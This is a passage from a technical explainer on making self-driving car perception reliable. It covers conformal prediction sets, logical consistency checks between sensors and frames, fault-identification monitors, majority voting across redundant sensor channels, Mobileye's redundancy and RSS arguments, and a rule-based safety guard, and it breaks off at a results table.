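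Approximate methods can also work for a car, because the decision to brake depends only on whether the probability of a collision is above the break-even point. Marra and colleagues describe algorithms that produce guaranteed lower and upper bounds and narrow them as time allows. If the lower bound passes 0.001 after a few milliseconds, the car can brake without waiting for the exact figure. Other researchers are speeding up the calculation itself. *DPNL* (2026) describes a method that explores possible worlds only as needed, and lists several systems that run such programs on graphics processors.

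It is even harder to prove in advance that small changes to an image can't change the conclusion. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* that finding an exact answer is computationally intractable in general. They developed an approximate method and used it to verify a safety property on a real driving dataset.

### Conformal prediction

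Conformal prediction replaces a single fact with a set of possible facts that contains the truth at a chosen rate. It doesn't require calibrated scores.

Suppose developers want the set to contain a traffic light's true colour at least 90% of the time. They collect 99 labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. For each image, they calculate 1 minus the probability the network gave the true colour, so a higher result means a worse prediction. They sort the results and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that value is 0.85, the set for a new image includes every colour with a probability of at least 0.15.

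Now suppose the network gives green 0.75, red 0.20 and amber 0.05. The set is {green, red}. The car acts only on conclusions that hold for every colour in the set, so it stops, because it may not go on red. A threshold of 0.5 would have given the reasoner green as a fact. This is like cautious reasoning over several answer sets, except that it ignores the least plausible possibilities.

In general, with n labelled examples and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the result at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is

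P(the truth is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds for any network, because a worse network produces larger sets. Its main assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case among the labelled ones would not change the probabilities. It applies only on average across cases. If one image in seven comes from a night drive, sets that contain the correct label 95% of the time by day and 60% by night still meet a 90% target. Marques and colleagues note that no method can guarantee the rate for every individual scene from finite data without further assumptions.

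Like overall accuracy, this average can hide errors on rare facts. When Marques and colleagues used the same final cut-off for safe and colliding paths, they flagged only 71% of the colliding ones with Qwen and 67% with Cosmos. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each outcome, but they need enough examples of the rare one. To limit missed pedestrians to one in 1,000, they need at least 999 labelled pedestrians. With fewer, the formula gives no finite cut-off, so every set includes the label "pedestrian".

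As with single facts, small error rates add up when the car needs several sets to be right at once. A different kind of score, called an e-value, can avoid this, as Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) show in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*.

### When conditions change

A set calibrated in dry weather has no guarantee in heavy rain, because the new images don't resemble the labelled ones. Marques and colleagues tested a milder change, using simulated scenarios that were absent from the calibration data. All 30 scenarios came from three families, involving sudden braking, pedestrians on the road or a wall. The target was again to flag 90% of colliding paths. The table shows the results on 15,321 test frames.

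| Method | Colliding paths flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) | Safe paths flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own yes-or-no answer | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| Raw scores treated as calibrated | 20.1% / 78.1% | 2.1% / 37.3% |
| Conformal, with one cut-off per outcome | 77.5% / 80.5% | 27.7% / 30.4% |
| Conformal, with cut-offs adapted to the scene | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

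Standard conformal prediction with a cut-off for each outcome missed about twice as many colliding paths as the target allowed. The method in the last row, which gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the current scene, came close to the target. But its formal guarantee doesn't cover new scenarios either, and the results were sensitive to the settings.

### The cost of caution

One objection is that a car that reacts to every possibility in the set will stop too often, and the last row of the table supports this. To flag nearly 90% of colliding paths, the monitor also flagged about half of the safe ones. With Qwen, this came to about 6,600 false alarms and 2,200 correct ones. These alarms were for single frames from deliberately difficult scenes, so the counts don't directly show how often a car would stop needlessly. Collisions are much rarer in ordinary driving, which would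 raise the proportion of false alarms, but the scenes are also easier, which could reduce the number of false alarms.

Marques and colleagues reply that more false alarms may be acceptable when a missed collision would be severe. By the earlier figures, a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, so preventing one justifies hundreds of needless stops. But hard braking can itself cause a crash, and passengers and other drivers won't tolerate a car that keeps stopping.

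The team also suggests that the car respond differently to an alarm when the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", which happened for about a third of the frames. The car could, for example, slow down and gather more evidence, and brake hard only when "unsafe" is the only possibility left.

Better scores reduce false alarms without weakening the guarantee. The scene-adapted method takes its scores from a small classifier applied to the model's internal state. When the team used the model's own answer scores instead, the method had to flag at least 95% of safe paths to catch nearly all the colliding ones. The false alarms therefore come largely from scores that poorly separate safe paths from dangerous ones.

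Logical rules can also make the sets smaller. Bortolotti and colleagues compute one set of possible facts and another of possible conclusions, then remove any member of either that has no match in the other. On a chest X-ray dataset, this reduced the average number of possible symptom combinations from 5.3 to 2.9. But the share of sets that contained the true combination fell from 91% to 83%, because a wrong set of conclusions can eliminate the correct facts. They didn't test the method on driving, and they list the BDD-OIA dashcam dataset among those with too many combinations to enumerate easily.

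For measurements such as position, the conformal set is a range around the estimate. Developers can use this range to calculate everywhere the vehicle might end up, but the ranges become very wide over a long manoeuvre. To be 95% sure that 90 consecutive ranges all contain the true value, a simple method has to make each range wide enough to contain it with 99.94% probability.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) narrowed the ranges by making them depend on the vehicle's state. A camera or lidar may be accurate along a straight corridor and much worse near a corner, so the team divided the space into regions and calculated a separate range for each. In a simple simulation of a car climbing a hill, the resulting sets of reachable positions were 21% smaller in total than the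 best result from a method that varied the range only over time. For a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, the total area shrank by only about 0.5%, and the proven distance from the walls grew from 20 to 21 centimetres.

The best result in each case took more than 200 hours to verify, so developers could run the verification before deployment but not while the system is driving. In the hill simulation, the calibration and test images had the same added blur, so the result doesn't show whether the ranges would hold if visibility worsened after calibration.

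## Checking the facts for consistency

Calibration and conformal prediction both depend on labelled examples that resemble the scene ahead. A car has no labels on the road, but it can still find some errors by checking whether its facts contradict each other. If the radar reports an object 20 metres ahead and the camera reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong, even if the car can't tell which.

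| Compare the facts with | Example of a failed check | Possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another sensor | The radar reports an object that the camera doesn't | Missed or invented object |
| Earlier frames | A cyclist becomes a pedestrian, then a cyclist again | Wrong class |
| The map | Two signals that should never be green together both appear green | Wrong colour |
| Physics | A car gets 1 metre closer in a tenth of a second, but its reported closing speed is 5 metres per second | Wrong speed |

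The error may also be in the information that the perceived facts are checked against. For instance, a fact can conflict with the map because the map is mislabelled, as it was in the Cruise crash.

### Writing the requirement down

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduced Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), a language for stating such checks precisely. It combines statements about time, such as "in the next frame", with statements about space, such as "these two boxes overlap", and it can refer to every object in a frame. One requirement is that a new object receives a class within a second and keeps it until it disappears. In the Tempe crash, the software's labels broke that requirement about four seconds before impact.

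Another requirement concerns objects that vanish. If the system is confident about an object that is far from the edges of the image, and the next frame doesn't contain it, then another object must have hidden it. With descriptive names for the parts, the formula is:

```
□ ∀a@x. ( (confident(a) ∧ far_from_edges(a) ∧ ○ gone(a)) → hidden(a) )
```

The symbol □ means "in every frame", ∀a means "for every object a in that frame", and ○ means "in the next frame". The symbol @x stores the frame in which a was chosen, so that later parts of the formula can still use a's position in that frame. `gone(a)` holds if no object in the frame has a's ID. `hidden(a)` holds if another object's box overlaps a's, either in the same frame or from one frame to the next.

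The team ran this formula on the labels that come with KITTI. In 17 of the 21 sequences, the check found objects whose "largely occluded" label didn't fit the other labels. In one sequence of 390 images, it flagged three cars in under two seconds. Evaluators often treat such labels as ground truth, so even a test with oracle perception may contain predicate errors.

The formula relies on the tracker to give each object the same ID in every frame. In a six-frame KITTI example, ID 3 jumped from a pedestrian on the right of the image to one near the middle within 0.04 seconds. Another requirement is that an object leaving on the right may return only from the right. It still passed because, with the IDs mixed up, no object met its conditions. A simpler check is whether an object's box overlaps its own box in the previous frame. This would catch the jump, since the box's left edge moved from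 pixel 911 to pixel 541.

### What a car can check while it drives

Checking an arbitrary STPL formula is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore focus on formulas that don't use a stored frame or object inside the scope of a second stored frame. For these, the checking time grows only polynomially with the length of the recording if the spatial parts use a suitable data structure.

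A large number of objects can still make checking slow. A formula that compares three objects at a time has to consider every combination of three, so doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by eight. The measured times for the disappearance formula, on 25 frames and a laptop processor, grow at close to that rate.

| Objects per frame | Time to check 25 frames |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.06 seconds |
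| 10 | 0.44 seconds |
| 20 | 2.4 seconds |
| 40 | 20 seconds |

At 25 frames per second, those frames last one second, so this program would fall behind on a busy street. A formula that applies to one object at a time takes far less time to evaluate. Checking that every object stayed within a given area took 8 milliseconds for 200 frames with up to 24 objects.

The program also works only on recordings, because symbols such as ○ refer to frames that a moving car doesn't have yet. A separate online monitor handles formulas that refer only to the past. Developers can often turn a requirement around to fit. In ASP, the disappearance check could become:

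```
suspect(O, T) :- frame(T), tracked(O, T-1), not tracked(O, T),
                 not near_edge(O, T-1), not hidden(O, T).
```

The car now finds out one frame late. At ten frames per second and 50 km/h, it has travelled 1.4 metres by then.

The check catches some errors so late that it is nearly useless to the driving system. One STPL requirement is that an approaching car in the current frame must also appear in the previous one. This requirement failed on a scene from nuScenes, another driving dataset, where a car had no lidar points in one frame and appeared in the next. Developers can use the failure to find the earlier miss, but by the time the requirement fails, the perception module has already found the car.

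### Working out which module is wrong

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, tried to identify the source of an inconsistency as well as detect it. They monitored the obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which has separate detectors for lidar, camera and radar and a fourth module that fuses their results. Three tests link each of the six pairs of outputs, making 18 in all:

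- The detection test fails if the two lists contain different numbers of obstacles in the area that both sensors cover.
- The position test pairs up the nearest obstacles and fails if any pair is at least 2.5 metres apart.
- The class test fails if any pair has different labels.

The tests are crude, so the monitor may report the wrong kind of fault. If the camera misses a pedestrian and falsely detects a post 10 metres away, both lists contain one obstacle, so the detection test passes and the position test fails.

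When a single test fails, either of the two outputs it compares could be wrong, but several tests together can narrow down the source of the fault. Suppose the lidar and radar each report one object and the camera reports none. The tests that involve the camera fail, while the test between lidar and radar passes. One method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failures, which here is a single camera fault.

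A second method uses a factor graph, which links each possible fault to the tests that could reveal it, to find the most probable set of faults. Suppose each sensor is wrong in 5% of scenes, independently of the others. A camera fault alone is then 19 times as likely as faults in both lidar and radar. If the lidar-radar test detects each fault 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm, it would pass with both faults present only 1% of the time. A pass therefore makes the camera fault about 1,900 times as likely as the double fault. But if the lidar and radar report the same nonexistent object, the test passes because they agree. The pass is then no evidence against the double fault, and the ratio falls back to 19. Antonante and colleagues give a similar warning about two classifiers trained on similar data.

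The number of simultaneous faults that the first method can reliably identify also depends on the tests. If the tests are perfect, Apollo's 18 are guaranteed to identify any combination of up to five faults. The guarantee drops to three faults if a test can miss when everything it compares is faulty, and there is no guarantee if a test can miss any fault.

The team tested these methods in the LGSVL driving simulator, using scenes such as an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and two turkeys on the road. The table shows each method's accuracy on 165 test snapshots. The last column is for the easier task of detecting whether anything is wrong.

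| Method | All faults identified | Faults in outputs | Faults in modules | Any fault detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable sensor | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Blame both sensors | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

The factor graph was best overall, but only about one percentage point better than always blaming whichever sensor the designers trusted less. It was the worst of the four at detecting that anything was wrong, because it sometimes classifies a failed test as a false alarm. A car could therefore treat any failed test as a warning and use the factor graph to find the source of the error.

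Accuracy also overstates the factor graph's performance, because most possible faults are absent from most snapshots. Antonante and colleagues report a recall of 67% and a precision of 85%, so the factor graph missed about a third of the faults, and about one in seven of those it reported wasn't real. It took less than a millisecond per snapshot.

In a further simulation, a deer crossed the road, and the radar detected it but the camera didn't. The monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. The lidar should have detected it but missed it too, so both the camera and lidar data showed an empty road and the alarm stopped. The alarm resumed when the radar detected the deer again. In ten runs with different light and weather, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave an average of 7.5 seconds'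 warning. All of these tests were simulated, and the monitor didn't control the brakes.

These tests compare objects one at a time. A system can also compare the relations between objects by turning each sensor's output into a scene graph, with objects as nodes and relations such as "behind" or "in the same lane" as links. Two sensors might both detect a van and a pedestrian but differ on which is in front. A small position error can reverse that relation while staying well within a tolerance of 2.5 metres.

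### Assuming that a missing object is hidden

The disappearance check flags an object that vanishes without an explanation. In *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind*, Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2019) describe a program that looks for the explanation by abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to something that would account for it.

In each frame, the program predicts where every tracked object should now be and measures how far each prediction overlaps with each new detection. An ASP solver then decides what to do with every track. It can match the track to a detection, end it, ignore it, pause it or resume it after a pause. If it pauses a track, it has to give a reason. Simplified, two of the rules are:

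```
1 { hides_behind(A, B, T) : track(B) ; missed(A, T) } 1 :- paused(A, T).
:- hides_behind(A, B, T), not overlaps(A, B, T).
```

The first rule requires exactly one explanation for a paused track: either object A is behind some object B, or the detector missed A. The second rule excludes any B that doesn't overlap A in the image. The solver ranks the remaining answers first by how few tracks they start or end, then by how much their matches overlap. When a car disappears behind a van, the system is therefore more likely to keep it in memory than to drop it and record a new car when it reappears.

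The system can then predict when and where a hidden car will reappear. In one recording, a car disappeared at frame 179 behind another car that was turning left. The system predicted that the hidden car would reappear at frame 202 and at what position in the image. Another rule issues a warning if the predicted position is in front of the self-driving car.

On 8,008 frames from KITTI, Suchan and colleagues compared tracking with and without abduction.

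| | Cars, without | Cars, with | Pedestrians, without | Pedestrians, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking accuracy | 45.7% | 50.5% | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Identity switches | 1,097 | 165 | 539 | 115 |
| Missed objects | 11,182 | 10,439 | 6,119 | 5,477 |
| False objects | 785 | 1,311 | 1,261 | 1,899 |

The large drop in identity switches matters for rules that use an object's history, such as who arrived first at a junction. But the number of false objects rose by 67% for cars and 51% for pedestrians, probably in part because the program kept objects that had gone or put them in the wrong place. The benefit also varies with the footage. On a 2017 benchmark of general street videos, accuracy rose by about five points but identity switches increased slightly. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* adds a 2020 benchmark of crowds filmed from above, where few people disappear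 completely behind others. Accuracy there rose by only 1.2 points.

The solver kept up with KITTI at about 34 frames per second. In artificial scenes with many overlapping objects, its speed fell from 32 frames per second with 10 objects to 16 with 20 and 2 with 50. With 100 objects, each frame took four seconds.

### Errors that pass and true facts that fail

These checks all measure agreement, and false facts can agree with each other. Suppose the perception module labels a crouching child as a litter bin in every frame. Every check in the opening table passes, because the label is stable, the position matches the lidar, and litter bins do stand beside roads. A network with a reasoning shortcut can be just as consistent if it reports every pedestrian as a red light. An object that no detector has ever reported is even harder to catch, because it has no track that could be lost and is missing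 from every detector's list, so the lists don't conflict.

A check may also reject something rare but real. For example, a rule that discards any pedestrian moving faster than people normally run would remove many tracking errors, but it could also remove a correct track of someone whom another car has just hit, as in the Cruise crash. Similarly, a car that was absent from the previous frame may be an error or may have come out of a garage, and a traffic light that isn't on the map may be a reflection or a temporary signal at roadworks.

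Checks based on physical limits are less likely to reject correct facts than checks based on how people usually behave. A solid object can't be in two places at once, so a real scene will never break that rule, although noisy measurements may appear to. But people do sometimes walk on freeways, and a check that treats this as impossible will reject the correct fact in the rare scenes where it matters most.

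### What to do when a check fails

Antonante and colleagues suggest that a car might respond to a fault by switching to a fail-safe mode or handing over to a human, but otherwise leave the response to future work. They also point out that faults differ in severity. An error in the position of a car on the far side of a divided highway matters less than a missed pedestrian ahead.

Deleting a doubtful pedestrian fact is tempting but dangerous, because under negation as failure the crossing then counts as clear. A safer design keeps a doubtful fact if it restricts the car:

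```
maybe_ped(T) :- ped(T).
maybe_ped(T) :- suspect(O, T), last_label(O, pedestrian).
go(T)        :- light(green, T), not maybe_ped(T).
```

The car now waits if a pedestrian is present or has just vanished without explanation. But the `suspect` fact lasts only one frame, so another rule has to preserve it until the sensors have a clear view of the empty crossing. By contrast, facts that give the car permission, such as a green light or an ambulance siren, should count only if they pass their checks.

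The system can also check whether the doubtful fact affects the decision. It runs the rules once with the fact and once without it, and if the decision is the same, the car needn't react to the doubt. If several facts are doubtful, the system also has to try combinations of them.

If the reasoner is a language model, the text it receives has to state any disagreement between the sensors. If an earlier step reconciles the sensors and writes "the road ahead is clear", the model cannot take the conflict into account. A description such as "the radar detects an object 20 metres ahead that the camera does not" gives the model a reason to slow down, though it may still respond badly.

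### False alarms and misses

Suppose that 1% of the facts of some kind are wrong, and that a consistency check catches 60% of the errors but also flags 2% of the correct facts. Out of 10,000 facts, it flags 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 198 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only about 23% of the flagged facts are wrong. Among the facts that pass, the error rate is about 0.4%, down from 1% before the check.

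Whether the car should react to such an alarm depends on the penalties, which were set earlier at 1,000 for a collision and 1 for a delay. If one in 100 of these errors would cause a collision when the car does nothing, the chance of a collision after an alarm is about 0.23%, and the expected penalty for ignoring the alarm is 2.3. Slowing down, with a penalty of 1, is worthwhile if it would prevent the collision. Hard braking is not worthwhile, because the traffic behind raises its penalty to perhaps 10.

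Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when the checks run constantly. The Apollo monitor ran its tests every 0.3 seconds, or 12,000 times an hour. If one run in 1,000 gave a false alarm, the car would have 12 an hour. Waiting for two failures in a row would reduce this to about one every 83 hours if the false alarms were independent, but a reflection or a shadow often lasts for several frames and could cause both failures. There is some evidence that comparing successive snapshots helps. When Antonante and colleagues combined two snapshots and added tests between them, the best precision for faults in outputs rose from about 90% to 97%. But at 50 km/h, a car that waits another 0.3 seconds for confirmation travels about 4 metres further before it responds.

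## Independent sensors and safety guards

A consistency check can detect that the camera and the lidar disagree about an obstacle, but the car still has to act. Developers of redundant systems build several channels, each of which takes its own measurements and produces its own result, and choose in advance a rule for combining the results to decide what the car should do. If one channel misses an obstacle, another may still detect it.

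### Misses multiply, false alarms add

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss one obstacle in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both channels, such as thick fog. Out of a million obstacles, each channel misses 1,000, including 50 that both miss because of the shared cause. The remaining misses overlap by chance on about one more obstacle, so both channels miss about 51. That is about 20 times fewer than either channel misses alone, but about 51 times more than expected if all misses were independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single condition makes several supposedly independent channels fail together.

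When most of the obstacles that both channels miss are missed for a shared reason, making each channel more accurate helps less than it would if the misses were independent. If each channel missed only one obstacle in 10,000, independent misses would coincide a hundred times less often, but the total rate of joint misses would fall only to about 5 in a million. A third channel that also fails in fog would remove none of the 50 shared misses. Reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1% would cut the total to about 11 in a million, even if each channel still missed as many obstacles overall.

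These figures are for a car that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle. Such a car also brakes for every false alarm from either channel. The table compares several braking rules, assuming that each channel gives a false alarm in one out of 1,000 empty scenes and that all errors are independent.

| The car brakes if an obstacle appears in | Misses per million obstacles | False alarms per million empty scenes |
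| --- | --- | --- |
| Its only channel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two channels | 1 | 1,999 |
| Both of two channels | 1,999 | 1 |
| Any of three channels | 0.001 | 2,997 |
| At least two of three channels | 3 | 3 |

Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* (2025) reports the same tripling of unnecessary braking when any one of three sensors can stop the car. A two-out-of-three vote, which can be written in one line of ASP, keeps the rates of both unnecessary and missed braking low.

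```
stop(T) :- frame(T), 2 { sees(C, T) : channel(C) }.
```

The rule makes the car stop if at least two channels report an obstacle. Under negation as failure, the system treats a disconnected radar as if it had reported no obstacle, so it needs a separate check that every channel is working.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar vote in BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The system normally follows a plan based on all its sensors together, but switches to a safe fallback path if at least two individual sensor channels detect a violation of a safety limit.

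The team also gives a simplified example of how redundancy reduces the testing needed. Three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them, respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the team estimates miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the errors are independent, a majority vote fails about 11 times in a million. Testing the combined system instead would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate.

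The hundredfold saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 takes place in conditions that blind two of the sensors. The vote then fails in about 111 of every million encounters, ten times as often as estimated. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case.

### What channels have in common

Weather can affect several sensors and the rest of the car at once. Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery. Late detections and long stopping distances therefore tend to occur together, so treating them as independent can underestimate the risk.

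Channels with different sensors may also share training data. If a camera network and a lidar network learned from recordings of the same streets, and those recordings included no overturned trucks, both networks may fail to detect one.

Shared code can also make channels fail together, since a bug in a tracker or clock affects every channel that uses it. Shared inputs can do the same. In BMW's simplified design, the radar, camera and lidar channels track obstacles separately, but each brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane. If all three use the same wrong lane estimate, they can all detect a stopped car but place it in the next lane, so none brakes. BMW's example leaves out lane errors for simplicity, though its lane estimate combines camera and map data.

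The risk from deliberate deception is harder to calculate. An attacker can look for conditions in which several channels fail together, so failure rates from ordinary driving are a poor guide to how often such joint failures will occur.

### Mobileye's redundancy argument

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, made a formal case for redundancy in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The paper sets a target of at most one safety-critical sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing a complete system to that standard would take more than a billion hours, or about a year of driving by 3.3 million cars.

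The paper proposes building three subsystems with different technologies. Each decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority prevails. The argument doesn't require perfect independence. It assumes that for any two subsystems,

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(one misses) × P(the other misses),

and that the same holds for "ghosts", or dangers that don't exist. If c is 1, two subsystems fail together no more often than independent ones would. A larger c allows more shared failures.

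If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and reports a ghost with probability at most p, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp². The 6 comes from the three pairs of subsystems and the two kinds of mistake. With p at 1 in 100,000 hours and c at 1, the limit is 0.6 mistakes per billion hours, which meets the target. Developers can therefore test each subsystem separately on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings.

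The argument depends on c staying small. In the earlier example with 5% shared misses, c is about 51. If the channels improve to one miss in 100,000 hours and still share 5% of their misses, c rises to about 5,000. If they also share 5% of their ghosts, the limit becomes 3 mistakes per million hours, or 3,000 times the target. When the channels share a fixed fraction of their mistakes, the combined error rate falls in proportion to p, and most of the benefit of squaring p is lost.

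Testing the subsystems for 100,000 hours can't determine the value of c. Two independent subsystems would miss the same danger once in 10 billion hours, and two that share 5% of their misses would do so about once in 2 million, so the test would be unlikely to contain a joint miss in either case.

Mobileye's paper instead gives physical reasons to expect a small c. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the paper argues that their errors differ, because fog makes a camera miss objects and makes a lidar detect nonexistent objects in the airborne particles. It adds that the car would drive slowly with its sensors affected, so an unnecessary emergency stop would be less dangerous.

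Later work casts doubt on the claim about fog, though not in direct reply to Mobileye. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that haze cuts a lidar's effective range to about a tenth of normal, and dense fog to about a hundredth. The same fog can therefore hide a distant obstacle from both a lidar and a camera. Slower driving would still help, provided the system recognises the fog.

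Werling and colleagues call BMW's channels "(mostly) independent" and model some of the influences that the channels share. In their example, the detection distance of all three channels depends on the obstacle's position and angle and on the car's speed, so a difficult angle can make every channel detect the obstacle late. This modelling covers the influences that engineers identify, but an unrecognised one can still make the estimate wrong.

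### From separate sensors to a primary, a guardian and a fallback

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a design with two completely separate self-driving systems. According to *True Redundancy*, Mobileye built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that uses only radar and lidar. Mobileye distinguishes this design from the common practice of combining complementary sensors. For example, if a camera supplies an object's class and a lidar supplies its distance, neither can replace the other. A car that drives on one system shows that the system can do the whole task, but not that its errors are independent of the other system's.

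Majority voting works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to brake. But if three systems put the centre of the lane in three different places, there may be no majority. Mobileye later proposed a more general design for such cases. A primary system predicts where the lane is, and a guardian checks whether that prediction is valid. If the check passes, the car uses the prediction; otherwise it uses one from a third system, the fallback.

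If the primary is wrong, the car uses its prediction only if the guardian also makes a mistake. If the guardian wrongly rejects a good prediction, the car goes wrong only if the fallback is wrong too. The combination therefore fails only when at least two of the three systems fail. If each fails independently with probability ε, the combination fails with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as a majority vote. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the combination's failure probability is about 3 in a million.

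Mobileye's *Driving AI* shows that a primary-guardian-fallback design is equivalent to majority voting when the decision is whether to brake. Suppose the camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them and so forms a majority.

The new design relies on the same assumption of independence. A guardian trained on the same recordings as the primary might accept the primary's wrong path through a construction zone. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also objects that the logic that hands control from one redundant system to another adds complexity and can itself fail. It finds that research on safety algorithms usually gives this problem too little attention.

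Mobileye has also changed how it describes acceptable safety. The target in the 2017 paper was a fatality rate 1,000 times lower than that of human drivers. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask that failures be at least as rare as in human driving statistics, and that the developer eliminate unreasonable risk and state openly what it counts as unreasonable.

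### A correct distance rule with a wrong speed

Mobileye's 2017 paper also introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for careful driving. RSS doesn't promise that a car will never be in a crash, since other drivers can hit it. Its aim is that the car never causes one. One formula gives the minimum safe distance to a car ahead that is moving in the same direction:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

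Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it must then brake at b or harder. The formula assumes that the front car brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

The first three terms add up to how far the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is how far the front car travels while braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that cars following the RSS rules don't collide in a model of motion along a lane. The proof covers only the cars' motion, and a real car has to get the distance and speeds from its own perception.

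Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), takes 0.3 seconds to respond without accelerating during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The safe distance to a stopped obstacle is 4.5 + 18.75 metres, or about 23 metres. If the perception module wrongly reports that the obstacle is moving away at 10 m/s, and the formula uses the same braking rate for the obstacle, it subtracts 8.3 metres for the obstacle's braking distance. The calculated safe distance then falls to about 15 metres.

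A car that started to respond at that distance would travel 4.5 metres before braking and hit the obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Treating every obstacle ahead as stationary would prevent this error, but the RSS paper notes that such cautious driving would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

A small sideways error can matter even more. The paper describes a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must immediately brake at 3 m/s² or more. If the vehicle is on the side of the road, the car doesn't need to brake hard. A sideways error of 5 metres, about 3% of the distance, can make the system mistake one case for the other.

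### A guard that checks the final command

Some developers apply distance rules like these in a safety guard, a module that checks proposed commands against explicit rules and replaces any command that breaks one. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia and the University of Antioquia in Colombia. The researchers attached it to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end driving network, without retraining the network.

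The network outputs a proposed command of two numbers, one for steering and one that runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The guard receives this command along with the network's object detections, overhead map of the scene and planned path, as well as radar measurements. It applies five rules to this information to limit the command.

| Rule | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Collision | Blocks throttle, then brakes, for an obstacle on the planned path |
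| Speed limit | Reduces throttle or brakes gently if the car is too fast |
| Red light | Brakes if the car is too close to the stop line for its speed |
| Pedestrian | Brakes early for someone in or about to enter the crossing area ahead |
| Steering | Allows less steering at higher speeds |

The collision rule considers only obstacles in a corridor around the planned path, so the car doesn't brake for every vehicle parked at the kerb. The corridor narrows if the path shows that the network is already steering around something. The rule uses two sources. One combines the camera's object detections with speeds from the radar. The other accepts any solid object in the radar data, whatever its class, so it can react to debris or an animal that the network can't identify. The guard calculates a stopping distance similar to the RSS distance and applies the stricter of the two resulting limits.

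The other braking rules compare the car's speed with the highest speed from which it could still stop in time. Suppose the car is driving at 15 m/s, 10 metres before a red light, and can brake at 6 m/s². The highest speed from which it could stop is √(2 × 6 × 10), or about 11 m/s, so it is about 4 m/s too fast. The guard divides this excess by a scaling speed. If the scaling speed is 10 m/s, the upper limit on the throttle-and-brake number is −0.4, so the car must brake at 40% or more. The red-light rule also restricts the car less when the light's detection is less certain.

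The guard then projects the command onto the allowed set, which means choosing the allowed command nearest to the original one. If the network outputs 0.3 for throttle and −0.1 for steering, and only the red-light limit applies, the guard changes the throttle to −0.4 and leaves the steering unchanged. If several rules limit the same control, the guard applies the strictest one. A command that satisfies every rule passes through unchanged.

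### What the KAUST guard gained and lost

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator with 100 pairs of short routes that contain unusual hazards. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other changes them. A route counts as a success only if the car completes it cleanly. The driving score measures progress, with deductions for infractions.

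| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
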